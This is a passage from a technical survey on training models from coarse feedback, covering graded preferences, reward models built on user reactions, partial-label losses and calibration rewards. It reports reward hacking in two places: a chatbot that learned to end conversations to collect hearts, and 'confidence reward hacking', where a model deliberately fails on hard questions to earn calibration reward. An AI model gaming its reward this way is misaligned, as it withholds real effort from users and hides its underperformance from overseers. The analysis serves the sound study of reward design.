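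The middle level, 0, can mean either that the replies are about equally good or that the rater is unsure which is better. The model treats both as evidence of a small difference. With cut-offs at −1 and 1, for example, it gives a tie a probability of 46% when two rewards are equal and 22% when they differ by 2, so training on a tie pulls the rewards together. If a rater who can follow neither of two proofs marks 0, the model is trained to score them about equally, even if only one is valid. A separate "can't tell" option would distinguish the two cases.

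### Reward models trained on ratings and reactions

Developers have often handled graded comparisons by hand, for example by requiring a reward gap of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues compared learned cut-offs with three of these hand-set methods, using three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Symmetric learned cut-offs had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations. On 448 held-out comparisons, they predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When cut-offs were instead fitted afterwards to a model trained with hand-set gaps, the exact level was predicted 16.1% of the time and a level within one 48.7% of the time.

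They also report that the average reward gap in the model's wrong choices was 87% smaller than for a model trained on plain better/worse labels. This is weaker evidence than the drop in the number of wrong choices from 433 to 282, because dividing every reward by ten would shrink the gap by 90% without changing any choice.

*WildReward* shows that a model can learn a useful ranking of replies from ratings of single replies, without any comparisons. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version chose the better reply 69.7% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to penalize models that favor replies for their length and style. The best of eight conventional reward models reached 62.8%. On RewardBench, the same WildReward model scored 86.0%, near the bottom of the group's range of 84.8% to 95.1%.

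The results depended heavily on how users react. People often complain when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data, where the refusal had been right. Without the correction, the smaller model's accuracy on tests where it should prefer a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

Most users give no clear reaction. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% were neither. The share of satisfied users could therefore be anywhere from 1%, if nobody in the last group was satisfied, to 83%, if everyone was. Peng and colleagues recovered some positive reactions from nearby messages and dropped the remaining neutral messages, so their model mostly describes the users who react.

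A thumbs-up button or a heart is a scale with a single cut-off. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would add a heart to a reply, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Replies with hearts made up 10% of the training data, to give the model enough examples. Under a proper loss, the model learns the frequencies in its training data, so its raw predictions are far too high, but dividing the odds by 111 can correct them. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

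The model forecast hearts well. When Han and colleagues included its forecasts in a training reward, at the highest weight they tried, hearts rose by 28%. But the chatbot's score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The chatbot had learned to end conversations, because that is when users tend to give hearts.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a problem with cut-offs in user ratings of commercial chatbots. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict thumbs well by recognizing the use instead of judging the reply. The developers ended up using these predictions only to help rank sampled replies, not as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

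### When different truths produce the same feedback

Essays with a mean of 6.5 and essays with a mean of 8.5 can get exactly the same ratings. No objective computed from the ratings can then favour the true distribution in both cases, and the same holds for every kind of feedback. Let $q$ and $q'$ be two different distributions of the truth, and suppose each piece of feedback $f$ has the same frequency $r_f$ under both. For any loss $\ell$ and any report $p$,

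$$\mathbb E_q\,\ell(p,f)=\sum_f r_f\,\ell(p,f)=\mathbb E_{q'}\,\ell(p,f).$$

The same reports therefore have the lowest average loss whether $q$ or $q'$ is the true distribution, so $q$ and $q'$ can't each be the only best report when it is the true one.

The proof uses only the frequencies of the feedback, so it applies to sets, star ratings and written comments. It also covers rewards, but if raters respond to the model's own answers, the frequencies must match for every answer the model might give. More elaborate training methods don't help, since they receive the same data in both cases. The proof applies to every quantity except those that are the same under every distribution that fits the feedback, such as the 50% probability that an essay's quality is at least 8.

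In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to accept. In the customer-service tasks, customers saw only the conversation, not whether the agent had done what they asked. A separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading the reactions more accurately couldn't have fixed this, because the customers didn't know the outcome. In a shopping task where users did know the outcome, the best version of this method kept four of five models close, for two weeks, to models trained on true outcomes, but the four had declined by day 60.

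Comparisons can omit how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another is slightly better on two other questions, so the second model wins two of the three comparisons. A developer who cares most about safety would want the first model, and one who weights every question equally would want the second, but both would record the same comparisons. Any algorithm that uses only those comparisons has to choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they don't want.

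The problem also arises when many people vote on two replies. If 60% prefer A by one point and 40% prefer B by one point, A is better on average by 0.2 points. If the 40% instead prefer B by five points, B is better on average by 1.4 points, but the vote is still 60 to 40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this point for almost every model of how people turn preferences into votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, an algorithm can't learn to rank replies by average reward without some information about the people who rated them.

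### Reporting a range

If the feedback fits many distributions, a model could report all of them. Human forecasters sometimes do something similar when they put the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. Such a report is hard to reward for honesty, though, even when everyone can see whether it rained.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) look for a score under which forecasters do best by reporting exactly the set of distributions they consider possible, whichever of those distributions is correct. They prove that no such score is strictly proper, and that a proper one must give every report the same score.

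The score must give people who honestly believe "any probability is possible" no reason to report anything else, whatever the true probability of rain is, including 0 and 1. That report must therefore score at least as well as every other report, whether or not it rains. For a forecaster who is sure that the chance of rain is 60%, reporting 60% must score at least as well on average as "any probability is possible". But it can't score better in either kind of weather, so the two reports must always get the same score. A similar argument covers other sets. Singh and colleagues cite related results going back to 2012, including one showing that such scores can reward false precision.

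In their solution, the decision-maker who will use the forecast announces a rule for turning a range into a decision and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. If the rule always uses the midpoint, a forecaster whose belief is the range 50% to 70% can report 60% and do just as well. So the decision-maker announces only that the rule will be random. After receiving the report, the decision-maker draws $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and acts on $\lambda$ times the lower limit plus $1-\lambda$ times the upper limit.

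Suppose the Brier score measures the benefit and every $\lambda$ is equally likely. A report of 60% is then right only when $\lambda$ is one half, and its average loss is about 0.003 higher than the honest range's. This works only if forecasters weigh their own uncertainty with the same $\lambda$, which they may have no reason to do. The decision-maker also needs to learn the outcome, which feedback in the form of sets conceals.

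Marked sets allow a simpler way to get an honest range, because the limits of the range are frequencies of marks. In the earlier example (60% {A, B}, 20% {A} and 20% {C}), A's probability lies between 0.2, how often raters mark A alone, and 0.8, how often they mark any set containing A. The designer can have the model forecast both events and can score each forecast with an ordinary Brier score. Similarly, if a model forecasts the essay marks correctly, its forecasts are enough to calculate the range from 6.5 to 8.5.

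Such ranges can be too wide to act on. *Updating with incomplete observations* (de Cooman and Zaffalon, 2003) proposes a conservative rule that allows for every possible marking process and ranks one option above another only if it is better under all of them. In the Monty Hall problem, the probability that switching wins is then between 1/2 and 1, depending on how the host chooses when he could open either of two doors. Switching is never worse than staying, but the rule doesn't rank it higher because the two can be equally good.

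In their medical example, a smoker has an abnormal X-ray, and ordinary updating puts the probability of lung cancer at 0.646. The patient's other test results are missing. If the patient has tuberculosis, the odds are nine to one against cancer. If the patient is short of breath but has no tuberculosis or bronchitis, the odds are about fifteen to one in favor of cancer. The conservative rule therefore leaves open whether the patient has cancer. Only about 7% of smokers with such an X-ray have tuberculosis in this example, but the rule allows for the possibility that results go missing mainly when they are positive. A doctor who knows that the tests haven't been done yet would give up useful information by following the rule.

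### Choosing the safest report

A model that must report a single distribution could choose the one whose worst possible average loss is lowest. With the marks in the A/B/C example, the true probabilities could be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.8, 0, 0.2) or anything in between. The safest report is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Its average log loss is 1.05 for every distribution in that range, and any other report has a higher loss for at least one of them.

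The infimum loss, whose optimum was (0.8, 0, 0.2), scores the model on the best-fitting member of the set. Scoring it on the worst-fitting member instead, with the loss $-\log\min_{a\in S}p_a$, leads to this report.

The safest report can be far from the truth when the sets contain a clear pattern. Suppose raters mark {cat, dog} for half of a group of similar photographs and {cat, truck} for the other half. The safest report gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. Two different situations could produce these marks. If all the photographs show cats and the raters added the other label at random, the safest report misses this, while set likelihood would have learned it. If cats, dogs and trucks each appear in a third of the photographs, the safest report is correct, and set likelihood wrongly gives "cat" 100%.

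The worst case can also depend on the loss. In *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016), a contestant plays against a quizmaster. The contestant knows each answer's overall probability but not how the quizmaster chooses which set to reveal, and the quizmaster tries to maximize the contestant's average loss. In the Monty Hall problem, the contestant's safest report is 1/3 for their own door and 2/3 for the other closed door, under both the log and the Brier loss. If the prize is behind the contestant's door, the loss is the same whichever door the quizmaster opens, so the quizmaster gains nothing by preferring one.

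In a slightly larger game, the safest report depends on which of the two losses is used. The prize is behind door 1 or door 2 with probability 1/3 each, and behind door 3 or door 4 with probability 1/6 each. The contestant has picked door 2, and the quizmaster opens either door 1 or both doors 3 and 4. The table shows the safest probability to report for door 2.

| Doors still closed | Log loss | Brier loss |
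|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The log loss depends only on the probability given to the door with the prize, so reporting 1/3 for door 2 in both situations makes the quizmaster's choice irrelevant. The Brier loss also depends on how the contestant spreads the other 2/3. Placing it all on one wrong door adds 4/9 to the loss, while dividing it equally between two adds only 2/9. If the contestant always reported 1/3, the quizmaster could increase the loss by leaving doors 1 and 2 closed whenever the prize was behind door 2. Reporting 0.38 for door 2 when doors 1 and 2 are left closed, and 0.28 in the other situation, removes this advantage.

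When everyone can see the outcome, the same report is optimal under all strictly proper losses, so the designer can choose among them for convenience. When feedback only marks a set of acceptable answers, the choice of loss can change the reported probabilities. Van Ommen and colleagues show that it makes no difference in some games, including those where every set has two members and the loss treats all answers alike. Their method protects against the worst marking process, which may be nothing like the one real raters follow. They acknowledge that people rarely try to be as uninformative as possible.

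### Asking for different feedback

The remaining option is to collect data that are more likely under some of the competing distributions than under others. For the essays, a designer could ask for exact scores on a random sample. Scores within the middle or high band differ by at most two points, so 50 exact scores from each band would estimate the overall mean with a standard error of at most 0.1, whereas the original range for the mean was two points wide.

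Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one reply with another. They collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs of replies, and the raters reported that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing the better reply. In a small experiment, people compared two models that differed on only three questions and said which they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons.

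In a larger experiment on real data, both methods chose the preferred reply about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by the amounts people had offered, training on amounts scored 56.7% and training on comparisons 52.8%, so the amounts helped the model get the more important cases right. But nobody had to pay what they offered, and Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each rater's amounts to have the same spread. The rescaling removes differences in how people use money as a scale, but also any real difference in how much they care.

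The most direct addition to marked sets is a small sample of cases with known answers. Suppose that in the A/B/C example, A is right in a third of the cases marked {A, B} and B in the rest, so that the true probabilities are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). An expert who checks a random 100 of these cases can estimate that third with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Since these cases make up 60% of the total, the standard error for A's overall probability is 2.8 points. Without the marks, it would take about 300 known answers to estimate A's probability as precisely. The marks alone could not determine this probability, but they reduce the number of cases the expert has to check by two thirds.

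Adding these known answers to the training data doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Suppose 10% of cases, chosen at random, have known answers, and the designer uses log loss for those and set likelihood for the rest. The optimum is then about (0.68, 0.12, 0.2), because set likelihood still pulls the model towards (0.8, 0, 0.2). More data in the same proportions wouldn't change this optimum. The combined loss is strictly proper if the loss on the sets is proper, because the true probabilities then minimize both parts and are the only minimum of the log loss.

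Otherwise, the designer can use the known answers to estimate how likely each member of a marked set is to be right. Each set's loss is then the average of its members' ordinary losses, weighted by those estimates:

$$\ell(p,S)=\sum_{y\in S}\Pr(y\mid S)\,L_y(p).$$

If the estimates are right, the average weight on each answer over all the sets is its true probability, so the loss is strictly proper whenever $L$ is. In the example, each {A, B} counts as one third of a mark for A and two thirds for B, so A's total is $0.2+0.6/3=0.4$, its true probability. If the shares differ between types of question, the designer has to estimate them separately for each type, which takes more known answers.

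The estimates also depend on which cases the expert can settle. Suppose the expert always recognizes A when it is right, but recognizes B only half the time when it is right and skips the rest. Among the {A, B} cases the expert settles, A is right half the time instead of a third of the time. The model's probability for A would be 0.5 instead of 0.4, however many cases the expert checked.

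## Corrected losses on finite data

Properness concerns the average loss over many marks of the same question. Real training data usually contain each photograph or prompt only once, with one marked set, and a large network can fit each example separately. It then minimizes the loss on the one set raters happened to mark, and the report that minimizes this loss can be far from the true probabilities.

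### A loss with no lower limit

Take the rater who marks the true answer and adds one of the other two by a coin flip. The corrected loss for {A, B} is $L_A+L_B-L_C$, which with the log loss is

$$-\log p_A-\log p_B+\log p_C.$$

If a report gives C a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly, this loss is −3.2. At 0.0001 it is −7.8, and it falls without limit as $p_C$ approaches zero. Over many marks of the same photograph, the loss would average out to the ordinary log loss, which is never negative, and if C was sometimes true, the sets containing C would give such a report a high loss. With a single mark, nothing offsets the last term, so a network that can tell this photograph from the others can push its training loss towards minus infinity.

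Training also never settles, because the slope of the loss with respect to C's score (the network's output for C before softmax turns scores into probabilities) is $1+p_C$, which never drops below 1. With the ordinary log loss, the gradient shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the label.

This is a backward correction, which adds up the ordinary losses with weights, some of them negative. The corrected loss can fall without limit when a negative weight multiplies a loss that has no upper limit. The Brier score, summed over the three answers, has an upper limit, and its corrected loss for {A, B} is never lower than −0.5. A forward correction instead scores the forecast $Mp$ of the marks. Its log loss, $-\log (Mp)_S$, can't go below zero, because $(Mp)_S$ is a probability.

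### Restoring a lower limit

Yoshida and colleagues give a condition under which a corrected loss has a lower limit. They write the loss in terms of scores $v$ that sum to zero:

$$\ell(v,S)=F(v)-\tilde y_S\cdot v.$$

Here $\tilde y_S$ is the virtual label of the set, and $F$ is a convex function that depends on the choice of loss. For the log loss, $F(v)=\log\sum_z e^{v_z}$. The corrected loss is bounded below if $F(v)-\max_S \tilde y_S\cdot v$ is, so $F$ must grow at least as fast as the largest linear term. The log loss does not meet this condition. For scores $(t,t,-2t)$ with large $t$ and the virtual label $(1,1,-1)$, the linear term is $4t$ but $F$ is about $t+\log 2$, so the loss is about $\log 2-3t$.

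Their remedy, generalized logit squeezing, adds a penalty on large scores:

$$\frac{k}{2}\sum_z |v_z|^\alpha,\qquad k>0,\ \alpha>1.$$

The penalty eventually outgrows any linear term. With $\alpha=2$, the loss in the example becomes about $\log 2-3t+3kt^2$, which is lowest at $t=1/(2k)$.

The penalty is the same for every set, so it only replaces $F$ with another convex function, and the loss stays proper. But the formula that converts scores into probabilities changes with $F$. For $\alpha=2$, the probability of answer $z$ is its softmax value plus $kv_z$. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and $k=0.1$. At the optimum, the softmax values are about (0.62, 0.22, 0.16), and adding $kv_z$ recovers the true probabilities. A designer who reads the softmax values as probabilities will rank the answers correctly but find the model underconfident. A lower limit on the loss also doesn't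 prevent memorization. If a network fits a single {A, B} mark perfectly, the new formula gives (1, 1, −1), which is the virtual label.

In 2021, Yoshida and colleagues compared three versions of the backward-corrected log loss, including one with no safeguard and one that used gradient ascent, on simulated data in which raters ruled out one wrong class at random. Gradient ascent reverses the training step when the estimated loss for a class turns negative. It gives the objective a lower limit but makes it improper. The table shows average test accuracy over 16 runs for a small network on handwritten digits and a larger one on CIFAR-10.

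| Version | Proper | Lower limit | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | yes | no | 83.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient ascent | no | yes | 89.2% | 36.9% |
| Logit squeezing | yes | yes | 88.6% | 50.0% |

Squeezing was clearly the most accurate version on CIFAR-10, where the larger network could exploit the missing limit more easily. When Yoshida and colleagues set $\alpha$ below 1, which removes the limit, accuracy fell to about the level of the other two versions. On the digits, the improper version did slightly better. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they didn't test the main benefit of a proper loss, which is accurate probabilities.

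### Guessing which member is true

The forward log loss has a simple gradient. Its slope with respect to the score of answer $y$ is $p_y-w_y$, where

$$w_y=\frac{M_{S,y}\,p_y}{\sum_j M_{S,j}\,p_j}.$$

If the model's current report is right, then by Bayes' rule $w_y$ is the probability that $y$ is the true answer behind the mark. Each training step therefore moves the model towards its own current estimate of the hidden answer.

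Expectation-maximization (EM), an older statistical method, does this in separate rounds. It computes the weights for every marked set from the current model, trains the model to convergence on the weighted log loss, and then recomputes the weights. A complete round never lowers the likelihood of the marks. Under coarsening at random, the matrix entries cancel, so the weights are the model's probabilities rescaled to sum to one within the set.

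In the earlier example, raters mark {A, B} 60% of the time, {A} 20% and {C} 20%. Starting from equal probabilities, the first round splits each {A, B} evenly and gives A a probability of 0.5, the optimum of the averaged log loss. The next two rounds raise it to 0.575 and 0.63, and it eventually approaches 0.8, the optimum of set likelihood. This increase comes only from the assumption about the raters.

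*Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced PRODEN, a faster version for neural networks. PRODEN starts from the infimum loss, which can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose A is always true, raters add B or C by a coin flip, and the model starts with probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for A, B and C. The infimum loss counts every {A, B} as B and every {A, C} as C, so training leads to (0, 0.5, 0.5) and stays there. PRODEN instead weights each label in a set by its probability, rescaled so that the weights in the set sum to 1. If the model fitted these weights fully in each round, A's probability would rise to 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and eventually 1.

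PRODEN starts with equal weights and updates them after every small batch of examples. Lv and colleagues argue that training the model fully in each round, as EM does, can overfit it to the poor early weights. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) adapts PRODEN to heart recordings with several candidate diagnoses.

Lv and colleagues' guarantee for PRODEN, like Cabannes and colleagues' for the infimum loss, requires every input to have one certain answer and no wrong answer that is always marked with it. The guarantee covers the loss they started from, but not the weighting procedure that replaces it. It also doesn't extend to questions whose answers are uncertain, as a counterexample from Yoshida and colleagues shows. There are four possible answers, and raters mark {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} or {B, D}, always including the true answer and choosing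 its companion by a coin flip. No wrong answer accompanies the true one more than half the time. But the four sets are equally common whether A and B are each true half the time or C and D are, so the marked sets can't distinguish the two cases.

Wu and colleagues and *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* use the same weights. Under their assumptions about the raters, the weighted loss is correct on average, even for uncertain questions, but only if the weights are computed from the true probabilities. The algorithm doesn't have those, so it uses the model's probabilities instead, and the theorem therefore doesn't show that a model that produces bad weights will correct them.

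Wen, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraged Weighted Loss for Partial Label Learning*, also use the answers outside the set. Their loss is

$$\sum_{z\in S}w_z\,\psi(v_z)+\beta\sum_{z\notin S}w_z\,\psi(-v_z),$$

where $\psi$ is a decreasing function, so the first sum rewards high scores inside the set and the second penalizes high scores outside it. They assume that each wrong answer $z$ enters the set independently with its own probability $a_z$. With fixed weights, a wrong answer then contributes on average

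$$w_z\big[a_z\,\psi(v_z)+\beta(1-a_z)\,\psi(-v_z)\big].$$

The paper's theorem uses $a_z$ where it should use $1-a_z$, so it is correct only when $a_z$ is one half. Under the corrected formula, answers that often appear alongside the true answer need a larger $\beta$. Wen and colleagues' guarantee covers choosing the most probable answer but not estimating its probability. The algorithm again takes its weights from the model.

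On CIFAR-10, with each wrong class added to the set 10% of the time, Wen and colleagues' loss reached 90.9% accuracy and PRODEN reached 89.7%. The method from *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning*, which should take the same steps as PRODEN, reached only 86.5%, so differences in implementation affected accuracy more than the new loss did. When Wu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 sets averaging seven of the ten classes, models trained with Wen and colleagues' loss learned almost nothing.

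### Estimating the matrix

Most corrections need the mixing matrix. A designer who has a sample with known answers can estimate the matrix by counting how often raters give each mark for each true answer. Without such a sample, designers usually look for anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. If a photograph definitely shows a cat, the probabilities of each mark on it form the matrix's column for cats. To find such a photograph, the designer trains a network to predict the marks, picks the photograph with the highest predicted probability of the mark "cat", and uses the network's predictions for it as the column. Because the column comes from one photograph, a single bad prediction can make the whole column wrong.

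de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) replace the single photograph with a group in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. They consider raters who give one label, which may be wrong. On half the data, they train a scorer to separate examples labelled "cat" from the rest. On the other half, they keep the highest-scoring examples, choosing the cut-off that gives the largest share of "cat" labels while keeping at least a minimum number of examples. The frequencies of all the labels in this group are the estimated column. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no entry in the column is off by more than

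$$\frac{2}{g}(R+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}}.$$

$K$ is the number of classes and $m$ is the number of examples kept. $R$ is the smallest share of non-cats that any group of the required size could contain, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. The gap $g$ is how much more likely the label "cat" is for a cat than for an example of any other class. With ten classes, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 0.10. If $g$ is 0.5 and $R+\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the first term adds 0.08. These are worst-case figures, but they show that a guaranteed estimate takes a lot of data.

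Sets make the matrix harder to estimate, because ten classes allow 1,022 different sets even without the empty set and the full list. A designer would have to assume a simpler pattern, such as one rate for each wrong class. Both estimation methods also assume that raters' errors depend only on the true class, and both use the clearest examples. Raters probably make fewer mistakes on a clear photograph of a cat than on a blurry one, so the estimated matrix may understate the errors on unclear photographs, where the correction matters most.

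### Failure with the exact matrix

Researchers have often blamed the poor performance of corrected losses on a badly estimated matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by giving forward correction the exact matrix. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs. With correction, test accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training early on, then fell until the two were equally poor. This study and the repair described below both concern noisy single labels, so neither directly shows what happens with candidate sets.

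Feng and colleagues attribute the fall to memorization. When an image has one label, the forward-corrected loss is lowest when the network gives all the probability to the class most likely to produce that label. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and the right label is still the most common one, that class is the label itself. A network that memorizes the data therefore gives the same answers with or without the correction. It is also 100% confident in every answer, so its calibration error equals its error rate.

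With candidate sets, the effect of memorization depends on the matrix. The coin-flip rater is equally likely to mark {A, B} whether A or B is true, so any division of the full probability between A and B minimizes the forward loss on a single example marked {A, B}. Memorizing that example needn't make the model certain of either answer. If raters instead mark {A, B} 40% of the time when A is true and 30% when B is true, the loss on that example is lowest when the model is certain of A.

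If data were unlimited and the network couldn't memorize it, forward correction would in theory give perfect calibration, but it would improve accuracy only on inputs where the errors change which label is most common. Feng and colleagues approximated this situation by training only a linear classifier on top of a network that had already learned general image features. The correction improved accuracy mainly when many labels were wrong, but it reduced calibration error substantially and more consistently.

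They then combined forward correction with pretrained features and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 90% random label noise, the version that kept the features fixed reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for plain forward correction and 76.0% for DivideMix, a method that separates probably clean labels from suspect ones. At 80% noise, DivideMix was more accurate, at 93.2% compared with 85.6%. It also did better on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with naturally occurring label errors, where it reached 74.8% and the better of the two new versions reached 72.2%. The paper's description of its results as "fully competitive" is therefore too generous. The benchmark table also has no entry for pretrained features and Mixup without the correction, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

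Forward correction also improved when Feng and colleagues increased the number of labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten. Its accuracy approached that of training on only the correct labels, and its calibration error was markedly lower. With ten independent labels per image, the observed label frequencies are closer to the long-run frequencies that the theory of proper losses assumes.

### A repair that gives up properness

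Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different fix in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*. They keep the forward loss and add a penalty based on the weights $w_y$. If the class with the largest weight isn't the one the rater marked, this is evidence from the model and the matrix together that the label is wrong. The penalty then raises the score of the class with the largest weight until it leads every other score by a set margin. The penalty's strength is proportional to the gap between the two largest weights, so it has little effect when they are close.

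Suppose half the labels are wrong, with errors spread evenly over ten classes. A rater marks "dog" on a photograph to which the model assigns a 90% probability of cat and 5% of dog. The weights are 0.64 for cat and 0.32 for dog, so the penalty favours "cat" at about a third of full strength. With this much noise, the penalty favours another class over the marked one only if the model gives that class more than nine times the probability.

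The table shows average test accuracy over five runs of 200 epochs with the exact matrix. The results in the middle column also use Mixup and early stopping.

| Data and share of wrong labels | Forward | Forward, Mixup, early stop | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 89.1% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% between similar classes | 87.5% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
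| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 54.7% | 57.1% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% random | 24.9% | 29.3% | 31.8% |

Standard techniques could thus provide much of the gain over plain forward correction, but the penalty added another 0.7 to 2.5 points. With an estimated matrix, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.6% on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise. It also helped with real human labels, adding 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, replacing the exact matrix with an estimate lowered forward correction's accuracy by 1.7 points, while early stopping alone raised it by 3.6.

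Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy. They don't claim that the new objective has the right optimum on unlimited data, and in general it doesn't. Suppose a blurry photograph is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, half the labels are again wrong, and the model outputs exactly these probabilities. If the rater marks "cat" or "dog", the marked class has the largest weight and the penalty is zero. If the rater marks any of the other eight classes, which happens 44% of the time, "cat" has the largest weight. Its score is only 0.41 higher than that of "dog", less than the margins of 0.5 to 2 that the paper tested, so the penalty pushes "cat" up and "dog" down. No mark has the opposite effect. The forward loss is already at its minimum on average, so the combined objective moves the model away from the correct probabilities and makes it overconfident.

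## Rewarding honest reports of whether an answer will be accepted

The corrections described so far try to recover the probabilities of hidden answers, so the designer has to know something about how raters choose their sets. The designer can avoid this requirement by asking the model for one answer and a confidence, meaning its probability that a rater or checker will accept that answer. Because the designer observes the verdict, they can score the confidence with an ordinary scoring rule, without a mixing matrix.

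The honest confidence is the probability that the answer will be accepted, such as 0.8 for A in the earlier A/B/C example. If raters accept some wrong answers, this confidence will be higher than the probability that the answer is correct. Most of the experiments below avoid this gap by comparing the model's answer with a known correct one.

The model chooses the answer whose acceptance it forecasts, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over the weather. The model can therefore always pick an answer that the checker will predictably reject.

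### How a proper score can pay for failure

Let $p$ be the acceptance probability of the model's answer, $c$ its stated confidence, and $v$ the verdict, 1 or 0. If the reward is minus the Brier loss, $-(c-v)^2$, the best confidence is $c=p$, and the average reward for this honest report is

$$-p(1-p)^2-(1-p)p^2=-p(1-p).$$

A model that is 60% sure of its answer therefore gets an average reward of −0.24. If it writes nonsense instead and reports a confidence of 0, it gets 0, the highest possible reward. The score is still proper and the reported confidence is honest, but the model has chosen an answer whose acceptance is easier to forecast.

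Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the membership reward to the Brier term. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$v-(c-v)^2.$$

The added term doesn't depend on the confidence, so $c=p$ is still best. The average for an honest report is now $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be accepted.

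A designer who cares a lot about calibration might double the Brier term, which changes the average to $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model then earns more by failing on purpose than by giving its best answer. The table shows the average reward for an honest report under four rewards.

| Acceptance probability | Brier term alone | RLCR | Membership plus doubled Brier | Membership plus log score |
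|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, failing on purpose is better than trying whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues show that, at every confidence $c$, the bonus for an accepted answer must be at least the loss for an accepted answer minus the loss for a rejected one. For the Brier score this difference is $(1-c)^2-c^2=1-2c$, which is never more than 1. For the log score it is $\log\frac{1-c}{c}$, which has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is enough for every confidence.

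### A test for any reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call deliberate failure of this kind confidence reward hacking. They consider any reward that pays $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, where both functions are smooth. The average reward is $p f(c)+(1-p)g(c)$. For $c=p$ to be the best report at every $p$, the slope must be zero there, which requires

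$$\frac{f'(c)}{1-c}=-\frac{g'(c)}{c}=u(c)$$

for some function $u$. The slope of the average reward is then $u(c)(p-c)$. If $u$ is never negative, the average rises until the confidence reaches $p$ and falls afterwards, so the reward is proper.

The other requirement is that better answers pay more. An honest report earns $p f(p)+(1-p)g(p)$ on average. When we differentiate this with respect to $p$, the terms containing $f'$ and $g'$ cancel, and the slope is $f(p)-g(p)$. Trying harder therefore pays as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so the designer only has to check that

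$$f(0)\ge g(0).$$

RLCR gives a reward of $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. At the same confidence, a right answer therefore never gets less than a wrong one, though both get 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term breaks this condition, because a right answer given with zero confidence then gets −1 while a wrong one gets 0.

The slope $f(p)-g(p)$ never falls as $p$ rises, so the average reward for honesty is a convex function of $p$. A model can reduce its acceptance probability to any lower value by sometimes writing nonsense. Because a convex function is highest at one end of an interval, the best policy on each question is either full effort or always writing nonsense. A model can follow one policy on easy questions and the other on hard ones, which makes the problem hard to notice in overall accuracy.

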